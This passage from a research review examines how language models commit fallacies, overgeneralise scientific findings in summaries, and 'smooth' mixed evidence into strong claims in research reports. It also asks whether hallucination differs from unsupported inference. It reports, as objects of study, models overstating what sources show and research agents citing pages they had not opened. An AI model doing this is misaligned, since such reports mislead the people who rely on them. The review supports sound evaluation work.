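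A 2026 competition used a better design. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes its 960 syllogisms, which are balanced across the four combinations of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable. A model that rejected every syllogism would therefore show no accuracy gap between believable and unbelievable ones. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports a high content effect in a small model, Qwen 3 4B, but warns that the competition's data and measures may not reliably separate a real effect from noise. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that reducing each syllogism to its abstract structure made content effects much smaller, as one would expect if the subject matter was causing the errors. Belief bias therefore seems real in some models, but these results don't show how often it affects summaries, because a user who asks for a summary doesn't set out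 two premises and ask whether a conclusion follows.

### Spotting fallacies in other people's arguments

Much of the research on fallacies and language models concerns whether a model can label fallacies in someone else's reasoning. A model could do this well and still generalise hastily in its own summaries.

LOGIC and MAFALDA are two influential datasets of fallacies. LOGIC, from 2022, consists mainly of short examples from educational websites, sorted into 13 types. MAFALDA, from 2024, has 200 texts and 23 types. In *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked models to label both datasets without first showing them labelled examples. GPT-4's best scores were about 51 out of 100 on LOGIC and 53 on MAFALDA, on a measure that gives rare types as much weight as common ones. A much smaller model trained on LOGIC examples reached 65 on that dataset.

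These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Follow My Lead* (2025) improved the labels given by Claude Sonnet 4 and other newer models by breaking the description of each fallacy into yes-or-no steps. The datasets also have limits. *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) uses LOGIC because its sentences are clear and simple, but notes that the dataset does not cover the full range of fallacies.

A deeper problem with such tests is that a model can score well by noticing that someone has cited an authority, without judging whether the authority is a good one. A speaker who cites a climatologist on climate change and one who cites a talk-show host use the same pattern of argument, but only the appeal to the host is a fallacy. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, found that test sets contain hardly any sound arguments of this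 kind. Two annotators identified only three in a sample of 183 texts labelled as free of fallacies.

To find out whether models do this, Singh and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write sound arguments that follow the patterns of fallacies. A classifier trained on one of the standard datasets flagged 59% of these arguments as fallacies, compared with 17% of the dataset's own fallacy-free texts. Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, flagged 38% of the arguments and 24% of the fallacy-free texts. But when the prompt asked only whether an argument was fallacious, not which type of fallacy it was, Sonnet 5 flagged the sound arguments less often than the fallacy-free texts.

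People have trouble with these judgements as well. The two annotators agreed on 86% of the 183 texts, but when one judged a text to be a sound argument that follows a fallacy's pattern, the other agreed only about half the time. Another panel accepted 93% of a sample of the newly written arguments as sound, but only 67% of the generalisations, the lowest share for any type. Those generalisations may have been badly written, or readers may find it especially hard to decide when a generalisation is hasty.

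A model can also fall for a fallacy that a user puts to it. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions that a model had answered correctly and had not changed its answer to when someone merely asserted a wrong one. They then gave the model up to three fallacious arguments for the wrong answer. One hasty generalisation was that silicon must be the most abundant element in the Earth's crust because sand is mostly silicon dioxide. (The most abundant is oxygen.) On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B held out against three hasty generalisations 44% of the time, GPT-4 79% and DeepSeek-V3 96%. All three models are now old. The arguments could also use invented facts, so a model that gave way may have trusted a false premise and reasoned sensibly from it.

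### When a fallacy is good evidence

Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, argue that many textbook fallacies are patterns of argument that can be strong or weak depending on their content. They judge an argument by how probable the evidence makes the conclusion, given how probable the conclusion was beforehand. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is a poor argument, because ghosts are improbable to begin with and nobody has a test that would reliably detect them. But if a drug produces no toxic effects in proper tests, it is reasonable to conclude that it probably isn't toxic, though this is also an argument from missing evidence.

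The strength of such an argument depends on how likely the tests were to find the effect. Suppose there is an even chance that drug D causes a certain rash in one patient in 100, and that nothing else causes this rash. If researchers examine n patients and find no rash, then

P[drug does not cause the rash | no rash found] = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99ⁿ)

With 20 patients the probability is 55%, hardly more than the 50% before anyone looked. With 300 patients it is 95%. The inference "We found no rash, so the drug doesn't cause one" is therefore very weak in a study of 20 and fairly strong in a study of 300. The sentence about the migraine study gives even less support for such an inference, because it leaves open whether anyone looked for side effects.

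The same reasoning applies to affirming the consequent. The improvement of 14 patients in 20 is strong evidence that the drug works if few such patients improve untreated, and weak evidence if nearly as many do. The argument is deductively invalid in both cases, so the formal label doesn't distinguish strong evidence from weak.

Hahn and Oaksford's account explains why recognising a pattern isn't enough to show that an output is faulty. Singh and colleagues found the mistake of treating it as enough in automatic detectors. Hahn and Oaksford do not present their account as a complete theory of argument strength, and it needs probabilities that a reader of a chatbot's answer seldom has.

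### Whether the names suit model output

A fallacy requires an argument, but models often state a conclusion without premises. If a summary of the migraine study contains only the sentence "Most adults with migraine improve on drug D", the reader has to supply the premise, and the obvious candidate is the study itself. On that assumption, the sentence is a hasty generalisation. But the model may instead be repeating the result of a larger trial from its training text, in which case it did not generalise from the 20 patients. If the user had asked about drug D without supplying a document, the answer would not show whether the model had generalised too far from some evidence or made the claim up.

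Calling the output a hasty generalisation is therefore partly a guess about where it came from. A more cautious reader could instead use the label to describe the relation between the two texts, meaning that anyone who concluded E from this study alone would be generalising hastily. That is true however the model produced the sentence, and it is all an editor needs to know to correct it.

One advantage of fallacy names is that they identify which step failed, whereas "hallucination" does not. Singh and colleagues build on the work of the philosopher Douglas Walton, who attached critical questions to each common pattern of argument. For an appeal to expert opinion, for example, one question is whether the person is an expert in the relevant field. The probabilistic account can accommodate these questions. *Capturing Argument in Agent-Based Models* treats them as alternative reasons that might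 undermine an otherwise plausible inference, and describes how probability theory can represent their effect.

Checking E means asking how many patients there were and how closely they resemble everyone else, while checking F means asking what would have happened without the drug. A reader warned only of a "hallucination" would probably check whether the study exists and whether 14 of its 20 patients improved, and would find nothing wrong. The corrections also differ. A larger and more representative study could support E, while F needs a comparison group. An illicit conversion needs no new data, because the writer only has to swap the sentence's terms back.

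The critical question is often more useful than the fallacy's name. Two annotators might disagree about whether F is post hoc or affirming the consequent, but both would ask whether the patients would have improved anyway.

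## Overgeneralisation in summaries and research reports

An overgeneralisation is a restatement that is broader than the finding in the source. Summaries of scientific papers are useful for measuring how far models overgeneralise, because a researcher can compare the restated conclusion with the original. Statement E, that most adults with migraine improve on drug D, would be an overgeneralisation in a summary of the 20-patient study.

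### Three signs of a broader claim

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the texts they summarised. These were 200 abstracts from leading journals, half of them medical, and 100 full medical articles. The researchers looked for three changes of wording:

- A quantity becomes a generic: "14 of 20 adults had fewer attacks on drug D" turns into "drug D reduces migraine attacks".
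- The past tense becomes the present: "the drug was effective" turns into "the drug is effective".
- A description becomes a recommendation: "patients improved on the drug" turns into "doctors should offer the drug".

A text counted as generalised if at least one of its conclusions was generic, was in the present tense, or was a recommendation. Two researchers coded the texts, and a third, who did not know which were summaries, coded 100 of them again. Agreement was high (κ between 0.79 and 0.95). The table gives the share of generalised texts for the 100 medical abstracts, the only set that all ten models summarised.

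| | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

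Newer models have since replaced all ten, so these figures describe models from early 2025 and before. Within each family, later models mostly generalised more, except for ChatGPT-4.5. Peters and Chin-Yee report that Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, but their counts make this doubtful for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which broadened 22 abstracts and narrowed two. If the two changes were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur about four times in 100,000.

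Instructing models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Of the six models given this instruction, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds by 76%.

The researchers also compared model summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries that experts had written for clinicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had an odds ratio of 4.85 for containing a generalised conclusion, relative to the expert summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). This is an average across systems that differed widely, with a ratio of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo when used outside ChatGPT and about 29 for DeepSeek.

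An odds ratio is easy to misread because it can be much larger than the ratio of the underlying shares. The odds are the share of texts with a generalised conclusion divided by the share without one. Llama 3.3 raised the share from 20% to 89%, or about 4.5 times, but raised the odds from 0.25 to about 8, or 32 times. If half of the experts' summaries were generalised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 83% of the models' summaries were, which is less than twice as many. The paper's abstract, Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* and Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* describe the models as about five times as likely to generalise, which would be roughly right only if experts rarely did so.

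### Broader wording and unwarranted claims

The three signs concern wording, and a broader wording may or may not be justified. Four statements about drug D show the difference:

| Statement | Sign of a broader claim | Does the study support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Drug D reduces migraine attacks | Generic, present tense | No |
| Most adults with migraine improve on drug D (E) | Present tense | No |
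| Some adults with migraine have fewer attacks on drug D | Present tense | Yes |
| Drug D helped most adults with migraine | None | No |

The third statement would count as an overgeneralisation even though the study supports it. The fourth is just as rash as E, but it would not count as one because it states a quantity, uses the past tense and recommends nothing.

Grawitch's main objection to the study, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, is that it cannot distinguish exaggeration from ordinary scientific inference when a summary departs from the abstract's wording. Abstracts in elite medical journals are among the most cautious texts scientists write, and the discussion sections of the same papers routinely go further. Readers also expect a summary to do some interpreting.

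Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this. They did not assess whether the original conclusions were warranted, and they agree that generics can be justified and useful. They judge summaries by faithfulness, arguing that someone who asks only for a summary should get the conclusion at its original breadth. Their results also weaken the argument that broadening conclusions is part of summarising, because the experts wrote for busy clinicians and their summaries were not significantly more generalised than the articles. The researchers note that press offices may generalise more.

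The study's examples range from harmless to serious. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek's summary changed this to "is associated" but kept the population and the comparison. Another abstract concluded that two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide were better than a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, which left out the doses and the 26-week period and added the claim of safety.

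Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, propose separating these cases by whether a reader can recover the missing context, since every summary leaves things out. The surgery summary loses almost nothing, but a reader of the dulaglutide summary can't tell that the trial lasted only half a year.

Judging a summary against its source also misses errors in the source. "Spin" is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. According to *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026), manual audits have found it in 47% to 71% of abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field. A summary that faithfully repeats such an abstract matches its source but still misleads the reader. Spin may also distort a model's own assessments. In *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025), it changed models'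 ratings of a treatment more than it changed experts' ratings.

### How people and models read a generic

A generic does harm only if someone takes it more broadly than the evidence allows. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees to rate conclusions from psychology and medicine on five-point scales. They also asked ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 the same questions, 50 times each. The table shows how much the ratings that people with advanced degrees and the models gave to generics, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", differed from laypeople's ratings.

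| | How widely it applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A scientist who writes a generic may therefore mean something narrower than the public understands, and the models' ratings are even further from scientists' than laypeople's are. Putting a conclusion in the past tense lowered laypeople's ratings of how widely it applies, but it also lowered the models' ratings less, if at all. This would fit with the models treating "was effective" and "is effective" as interchangeable.

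High ratings may be correct. DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing related findings, and many of the conclusions, such as the one about statins, have plenty of other supporting evidence. The question about how widely a claim applies is also ambiguous, because a rater might report how broad the sentence sounds or how broadly they believe it is true.

The researchers also asked how best to report a finding. ChatGPT-5 chose a bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", 52% of the time, while only 6% of the people who expressed a preference did. DeepSeek had rated generics as the most widely applicable but chose the generic only 4% of the time, so a model's rating of generics doesn't reliably predict whether it will choose them.

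### Certainty in newer models

The closest test on newer models measures how certain claims sound instead of how broad they are. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models rewrite 397 one-sentence scientific findings as if for *The New York Times*. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged which version sounded more certain, without being told which was the original.

| Model | More certain | Less certain | Unchanged |
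|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 31% |

GPT-5.4 lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it, so not every model tends to exaggerate. Published news reports of the same findings changed the certainty in 24% of cases, though journalists may have had other information and aims. Human annotators agreed only weakly on these judgements (about 0.25, on a scale like that of κ), but the judging model matched their average judgement better than the typical annotator did.

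Repeated paraphrasing can make the problem worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% of them became more certain after one round, and 40% after five rounds in which the model rewrote its own output.

Two practical findings from 2025 did not hold in this study. Setting the temperature to 0 made changes in certainty more common, and an instruction against unsupported content slightly reduced them. Telling the models to preserve certainty reduced them more. With all the instructions combined, the share of plain paraphrases that became more certain fell from 27% to 19%, averaged across five models, but 40% still became either more or less certain. The two studies' results don't contradict each other, because they measured different properties and shared only one model, Llama 3.3. But neither a low temperature nor a request for accuracy is a dependable safeguard.

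### Why models broaden claims

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models learn to overgeneralise from their training texts, because scientists often generalise too far. They also suggest that people who rate answers during training prefer ones that sound confident and widely applicable. In support, they note that ChatGPT-4.5, then still a preview, generalised less than most of the other new models they tested, but a single model is weak evidence.

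They propose that the accuracy prompt failed because of an "ironic rebound", as when a person told not to think of a pink elephant thinks of one. This is speculative, and the later result with a similar instruction counts against it as a general explanation.

Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen the claims they "believe", and found almost no correlation (about −0.1) between a model's assessment of a claim and how it changed the claim. They suggest that models may instead copy the conventions of a genre. Science journalists favour confident verbs such as "discovered", and all five models in the main experiment changed certainty more often when they wrote news than when they paraphrased the same findings. But genre doesn't explain why they also changed it in plain paraphrases. Belem and colleagues also suggest that training may reward decisive answers, but their experiments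 don't identify the cause.

### Smoothing in research reports

A research agent that reads 20 documents and writes a report can go wrong in more ways than a model summarising one abstract. It can leave out a conflicting study, or combine several modest findings into a strong claim. In June 2026, *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) noted that overclaiming still had no dedicated measure.

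Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, introduced one in October. They call a claim "smoothed" if it draws on several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants. Their method, SmoothScore, uses language models at every step:

1. Extract the report's main conclusions, typically four to eight, with their hedges and conditions.
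2. Search the full text of every cited document twice, once for evidence that supports the conclusion and once for evidence that contradicts or limits it.
3. Identify the topics that the documents discuss and merge duplicates.
4. Sort the evidence by topic, so that findings for and against the same point are side by side.
5. Score the conclusion from 1 to 5 by the smallest change that would make it faithful to the evidence.

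| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Change something central, such as the scope or the confidence |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

The score depends on what the evidence shows, not on how many items support or oppose the claim. One report predicted that a training method would become "a mainstream component" of building reasoning models. The searches found 61 supporting items and 77 opposing ones, but the claim scored 2 because most of the opposing evidence showed only that the method has limits and rivals, and a mainstream method can have both.

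The researchers tested seven systems on four sets of questions that require combining many sources. The first four numeric columns show the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more, and the last shows the range for scores of 4 or 5.

| System | ResearcherBench | ScholarQA-CS2 | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics | Scores of 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1–3% |
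| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 32% | 23% | 23% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51% | 45% | 52% | 54% | 3–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 46% | 54% | 58% | 5–9% |
| QUEST | 55% | 64% | 68% | 73% | 12–23% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 68% | 59% | 62% | 7–13% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 90% | 85% | 92% | 23–35% |

The gap between systems is much wider than the differences between question sets. The number of citations probably doesn't explain Gemini Deep Research's scores. It also cited the most documents, 31 to 49 per report on average, which creates more chances to find opposing evidence, but among reports by the same system, the number of citations was almost unrelated to smoothing.

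### Why a support check misses smoothing

Claim-by-claim checking usually asks whether a cited source supports a claim, and a claim that smooths over mixed evidence often passes. One report by GPT-5.6 Luna concluded that generating images as a sequence of tokens looked more promising than diffusion, the rival method. In one paper it cited, people preferred a token-based model's images to a diffusion model's, but a table in the same paper shows the token-based model scoring lower on an automatic test. A yes-or-no check can accept the conclusion based on the first result and miss the second. The judge, given the evidence from all the cited documents, scored the conclusion a 4.

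Singha Roy and colleagues use the term "unsupported composition" for claims that combine findings nobody has tested together. For example, three techniques had each made models cheaper to run in some settings, and a report concluded that using all three "ensures" that very large models stay fast. They use "scope expansion" for turning a result from one setting into a general rule, and "premature closure" for claiming that a method "fundamentally resolves" a problem it only reduces.

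### How far to trust the scores

To validate GPT-5 as the judge, two of the researchers scored 73 claims without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point 96% of the time. The judge agreed with the first researcher about as often, at 56% and 93%. But of the claims the judge scored 3 or higher, that researcher scored only 62% at 3 or higher, so individual flags need checking.

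The 73 claims came from three systems. The judge and the researcher both ranked Luna best, then DR Tulu, then Gemini. Luna's average score was 0.75 points above Gemini's according to the researcher and 1.33 points above according to the judge, so the order is more trustworthy than the size of the gap. No outside annotators took part, and people did not check the scores of the other four systems.

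SmoothScore also has two limitations. It covers only the documents that a report cites, so a report that cites only favourable studies can score well. It also doesn't penalise excessive caution, which *CalBrief* (Fu, Kang and Zhao, 2026) shows is a real risk. Three models had to label each of 96 research conclusions as having moderate or weak support. When they could also answer "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence", their average F1 score against human labels fell from 0.53 to 0.22 (out of 1), largely because they switched to the new options. *CalBrief* also includes a useful rule against overcorrecting: a conclusion isn't weak just because its scope is narrow, provided that it stays within that scope.

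Some smoothing seems to occur because agents don't read what they cite. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited on ResearcherBench and otherwise relied on search extracts. Sonnet 5 opened 2%, though its search results may have included page text that the researchers couldn't see. The researchers had each model write the reports again with the full documents, with instructions to match each conclusion to the evidence, or with both. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

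| | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions | 26% | 44% |
| With full documents | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

A quarter of Sonnet 5's conclusions needed a substantial change even when the model had the documents containing the qualifications and was instructed to use them. Missing information is therefore only part of the cause.

### Words, scope and the weighing of evidence

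The two designs locate the error in different places.

| Where the error lies | Peters and Chin-Yee | Singha Roy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Measured directly | Counted only if they change the conclusion |
| Scope | Measured only where grammar reveals it | Measured against the cited evidence |
| Weighing of evidence | Not measured | Measured within the cited documents |

Identifying a hasty generalisation requires checking how many cases it rests on and how typical they are. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries with their source texts, so "overgeneralisation" is the best term for what they measured. Some of the summaries they flagged, such as the one about dulaglutide, may also be hasty generalisations, but their coding doesn't distinguish these from harmless changes of tense.

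SmoothScore comes closer to measuring hasty generalisation because it compares each conclusion with the evidence, but of the patterns it covers, only scope expansion is clearly a hasty generalisation. Ignoring a contrary study is a failure to weigh the evidence properly, and assuming that three techniques will work together is an untested prediction, but neither necessarily involves generalising from too few cases. Singha Roy and colleagues did not publish a count for each pattern, so the share of smoothed claims that are hasty generalisations is unknown.

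## Are invented answers and unsupported conclusions different phenomena?

Two errors can differ in one respect and not in another. A typing slip and a spelling that the writer never learned can leave the same wrong word on the page, and a proofreader corrects both in the same way. But they have different causes, and only the second writer needs a spelling lesson. Invented answers and unsupported conclusions could likewise differ in any of four ways:

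- in definition, if a stated rule separates them
- in behaviour, if one can become more common while the other becomes rarer
- in cause, if different processes produce them
- in remedy, if a measure that removes one leaves the other in place

### The hidden premise

Logic offers an argument against any sharp line. Statement E, that most adults with migraine improve on drug D, doesn't follow from a study in which 14 of 20 patients did. It does follow if one adds a premise:

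1. In the study, 14 of 20 adults with migraine improved on drug D.
2. Those 20 are typical, so about the same share of all adults with migraine would improve.
3. Therefore, most adults with migraine would improve on drug D.

The reasoning is now valid, and the fault is now in the second line, a factual statement for which the model has no basis. Described this way, E rests on an invented fact. Any invalid argument can be made valid like this by adding the premise "if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion." For example, statement F, that the drug caused the improvement, follows if we add that nothing else could have caused it.

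If this argument erased the distinction between invented answers and unsupported conclusions, it would also turn sound weather forecasts into inventions. A forecast becomes a valid deduction when one adds the premise that tomorrow will resemble past days with similar readings, yet nobody would call it an invention. Adding the premise only changes the question from how well the evidence supports the conclusion to how well it supports the premise. Either way, the evidence supports the forecast well and E badly.

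The argument does show that logical validity can't distinguish invented answers from unsupported conclusions. Comparing how likely a claim is with and without the source distinguishes them better.

| Claim | Without the study | With the study |
|---|---|---|
| C, the Canadian licence | Improbable | About as improbable |
| D, migraine is more common in women | Probable | Just as probable |
| E, most adults with migraine improve | Uncertain | More probable, but not enough |

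The 20 patients may not be typical, but their results probably make E somewhat more likely. The study gives almost no support to the claim about Canada. So an unsupported inference has some supporting evidence, but not enough to justify it, while an invented answer has almost none.

The line between invented answers and unsupported conclusions is blurred because support comes in degrees. A user's job as a software engineer makes it slightly more likely that they live in a modern apartment, so a strict reader could put the claim that they do under either category.

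People can still apply the distinction when a model writes out its steps. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, records unsupported premises and invalid inferences separately. Two members of one laboratory independently coded 334 steps from 48 pieces of written reasoning. They agreed fairly well on both unsupported premises (κ = 0.65) and invalid inferences (κ = 0.73), though they received the text already divided into steps.

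One of the survey's examples is an almost pure case of unsupported inference, because the model invented nothing. A puzzle asks which clues are enough to identify a number, 43. The second and third clues both state only that the first digit is one more than the second. The model concluded that these two clues together were enough, although nine two-digit numbers fit them, from 10 to 98.

Another example is harder to classify. A model wrote that 1,024 divided by 33 leaves a remainder of 29, when the remainder is 1. Yu and colleagues code this as an invalid inference because the model miscalculated, but the sentence on its own is a false statement of fact.

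### What researchers mean by "distinct"

Sun and colleagues, who measured what models claim about users from three facts, call over-inference "distinct from factual hallucination" because it concerns a person rather than the world. This distinction is based on subject matter, so a made-up birthday would be over-inference if it were given for a user and factual hallucination if it were given for a public figure, though the model has made the same kind of error. Since most of what they count as over-inference is fabrication, their distinction doesn't separate invented answers from unsupported conclusions.

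The two papers disagree less than their wording suggests. Singha Roy and colleagues describe measuring smoothed claims as "a special case of hallucination detection", which sounds like the opposite view, but a special case can have its own definition. They call a claim smoothed only if some of the evidence supports at least part of it, which excludes pure invention.

Surveys often put both errors under one heading. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, define hallucination as plausible output that is inconsistent with the input, the context or the facts. Under that heading they describe a detector that treats logical errors and fabrication as two of six types. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) lists hallucination and logical inconsistency as separate classes of "reasoning failures". But it uses "logical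 inconsistency" to mean self-contradiction, and E contradicts nothing, so neither class fits E well.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) explains hallucination itself as faulty inference. On this account, a model hallucinates when strong associations from training lead it to give a different answer from the one the prompt logically supports. This is a claim about cause, and it could be true even if the two errors have separate definitions.

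### Reasoning models and factual errors

The best-known evidence that invented answers and unsupported conclusions behave differently comes from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Wang and colleagues reviewed work up to June 2025 and concluded that these models do better on complex tasks but can hallucinate more on simple factual ones. If models invent more answers as their logic improves, the two errors are unlikely to be the same phenomenon.

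Yu and colleagues tested this evidence against a strict standard. A single change to a model must satisfy both

ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F

where ΔR is the change in reasoning ability, ΔF is the change in factual reliability, and the two values of δ are the smallest changes that matter. Everything else must stay the same. None of the 58 sources they examined meets the standard, mostly because the studies compare whole systems that differ in several ways at once.

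The training method seems to matter a great deal. One study compared 12 pairs of systems on two sets of factual questions. All four pairs trained first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning improved on both sets, while the three pairs trained by reinforcement learning alone got worse on one of them, TriviaQA.

In *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to prompts about things that don't exist, reasoning models hallucinated more than other models. But more reasoning did not raise the rate, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B did better at medium reasoning effort than at low.

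Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Thinking to Recall* by switching reasoning on and off in the same model. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on two sets of 1,000 factual questions, drew up to 100 answers to each question, and counted the questions that received at least one right answer. Reasoning raised this count for every model on both sets, even though about 90% of the questions in one set needed only a single fact.

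Part of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation rather than logic. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on a single attempt was 20.6% on one set without reasoning, and 26.2% when its reasoning was replaced with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The extra computation seems to help the model retrieve what it has stored. Recalling related facts helped further.

These results are compatible with *PhantomBench*. A model that retrieves more facts will answer more questions correctly, but if it also abstains less, it will invent more answers when no right answer exists. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning reduces abstention, even on unanswerable questions. So the 2025 pattern does not always hold. Claude Fable 5.2, running at its maximum effort setting, had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience in late 2026, which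 suggests that more reasoning does not always make factual recall worse.

A proven trade-off would still not settle the question, because success at mathematics measures how well a model draws conclusions that follow, while E is a failure to withhold a conclusion that doesn't follow. DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model, yet it answered most of the school problems from which researchers had removed a necessary number.

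### Both errors in the same models

A direct test would measure both errors in many models and calculate how closely their rates correlate. No one seems to have done this, but two published sets of results allow rough estimates of the correlation.

Sun and colleagues give separate figures for fabricated and stereotyped claims. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests models on small artificial worlds in which a program has the right answer to every question. Some questions concern a grid of rooms with hazards such as fire and floods, and others concern the record of an AI agent's work at a computer terminal. Both settings include questions about causes or consequences, as well as questions that test whether a model reports that the evidence is not enough to determine the answer.

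| Nearest to invention | Nearest to unsupported inference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated share of claims (Sun and colleagues) | Stereotyped share of claims | −0.49 |
| Fabricated claims per response (Sun and colleagues) | Stereotyped claims per response | +0.41 |
| Definite answer without enough evidence, terminal (Liu and colleagues) | Wrong about causes | +0.91 |
| Definite answer without enough evidence, grid (Liu and colleagues) | Wrong about causes or consequences | +0.09 |

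The correlations in the first two rows have opposite signs, even though they use the same 12 models and the same claims. The first correlation uses shares of one total, so a larger share for one kind of claim leaves less for the others, which lowers the correlation. Models that write longer answers make more claims of every kind, which raises the second correlation. With so few models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

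The 0.91 correlation probably reflects general ability, since a weak model does badly on most tasks. The reasoning models were also allowed many more tokens in that test, but the correlation is about as high within each group as it is overall. On the grid, nearly every model was good at admitting ignorance, so there was little variation in that score to correlate with anything else.

Liu and colleagues infer from the uneven results that the errors come from "qualitatively distinct failure modes", but the unevenness may be due as much to the questions as to the model. On the grid, GPT-5.5 got 25% of the causal questions wrong and 0.1% of those that tested whether it admitted ignorance. At the terminal, it got 0.9% of the causal questions wrong and 23% of the others. If each kind of error reflected a stable weakness in the model, the same kind should be more common in both settings.

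Their comparison of the same models with and without extended thinking is more persuasive. In the grid tests, thinking cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's misreadings of the information in front of it from 2.8% to 1.1%, but raised its causal errors from 19.7% to 24.0%. Claude Opus 4.6's error rates moved in the same directions. One setting can therefore reduce one kind of error and increase another, though misreading a given fact isn't the same as inventing one. In the terminal tests, however, thinking improved Sonnet's results in every category.

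The results of Singha Roy and colleagues are the clearest sign that invention and overreach can occur separately. Their lowest grade, 5, covers conclusions that need replacing, including pure inventions.

| | Conclusions scored | Needed a material change (3–5) | Needed replacing (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 842 | 91% | 6 |
| QUEST | 759 | 61% | 22 |

Gemini overstated its evidence far more often, but QUEST produced more conclusions with no supporting evidence. The counts of 6 and 22 are small and cover only each report's main conclusions, so they exclude any invented details elsewhere in the reports.

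### What text embeddings can detect

If two errors leave different traces in the text, one detector may catch the first and miss the second. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, looks for such traces in embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. It can be treated as a point on a sphere, with texts on similar subjects close together. Marín distinguishes three types of error:

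- In type I, an unfaithful answer stays closer to the question than to the document it should draw on.
- In type II, called confabulation, the answer lies outside the region where plausible answers to the question fall. Examples are invented institutions and made-up mechanisms.
- In type III, a factual error lies inside that region, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia.

For type I, Marín divides two angles:

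grounding index = angle between answer and question ÷ angle between answer and document

An index value below 1 indicates that the answer ignored the document. The index correctly ranked about 80% of random pairs of one good and one bad answer from a standard test set, where chance is 50%. Simple text similarity ranked 94% correctly, but it does not show whether the answer used the document.

Such sets may be too easy, because a language model wrote the false answers on request. For type II, Marín therefore had a person without expert knowledge answer 212 questions from memory. The correct answer was closer to the question than the false one in 69% to 78% of cases, depending on which program made the embeddings. On the standard set, the range was 88% to 97%. Detection was near chance (57%) for topics with a fixed template, such as database commands, and 88% for questions about how the world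 works.

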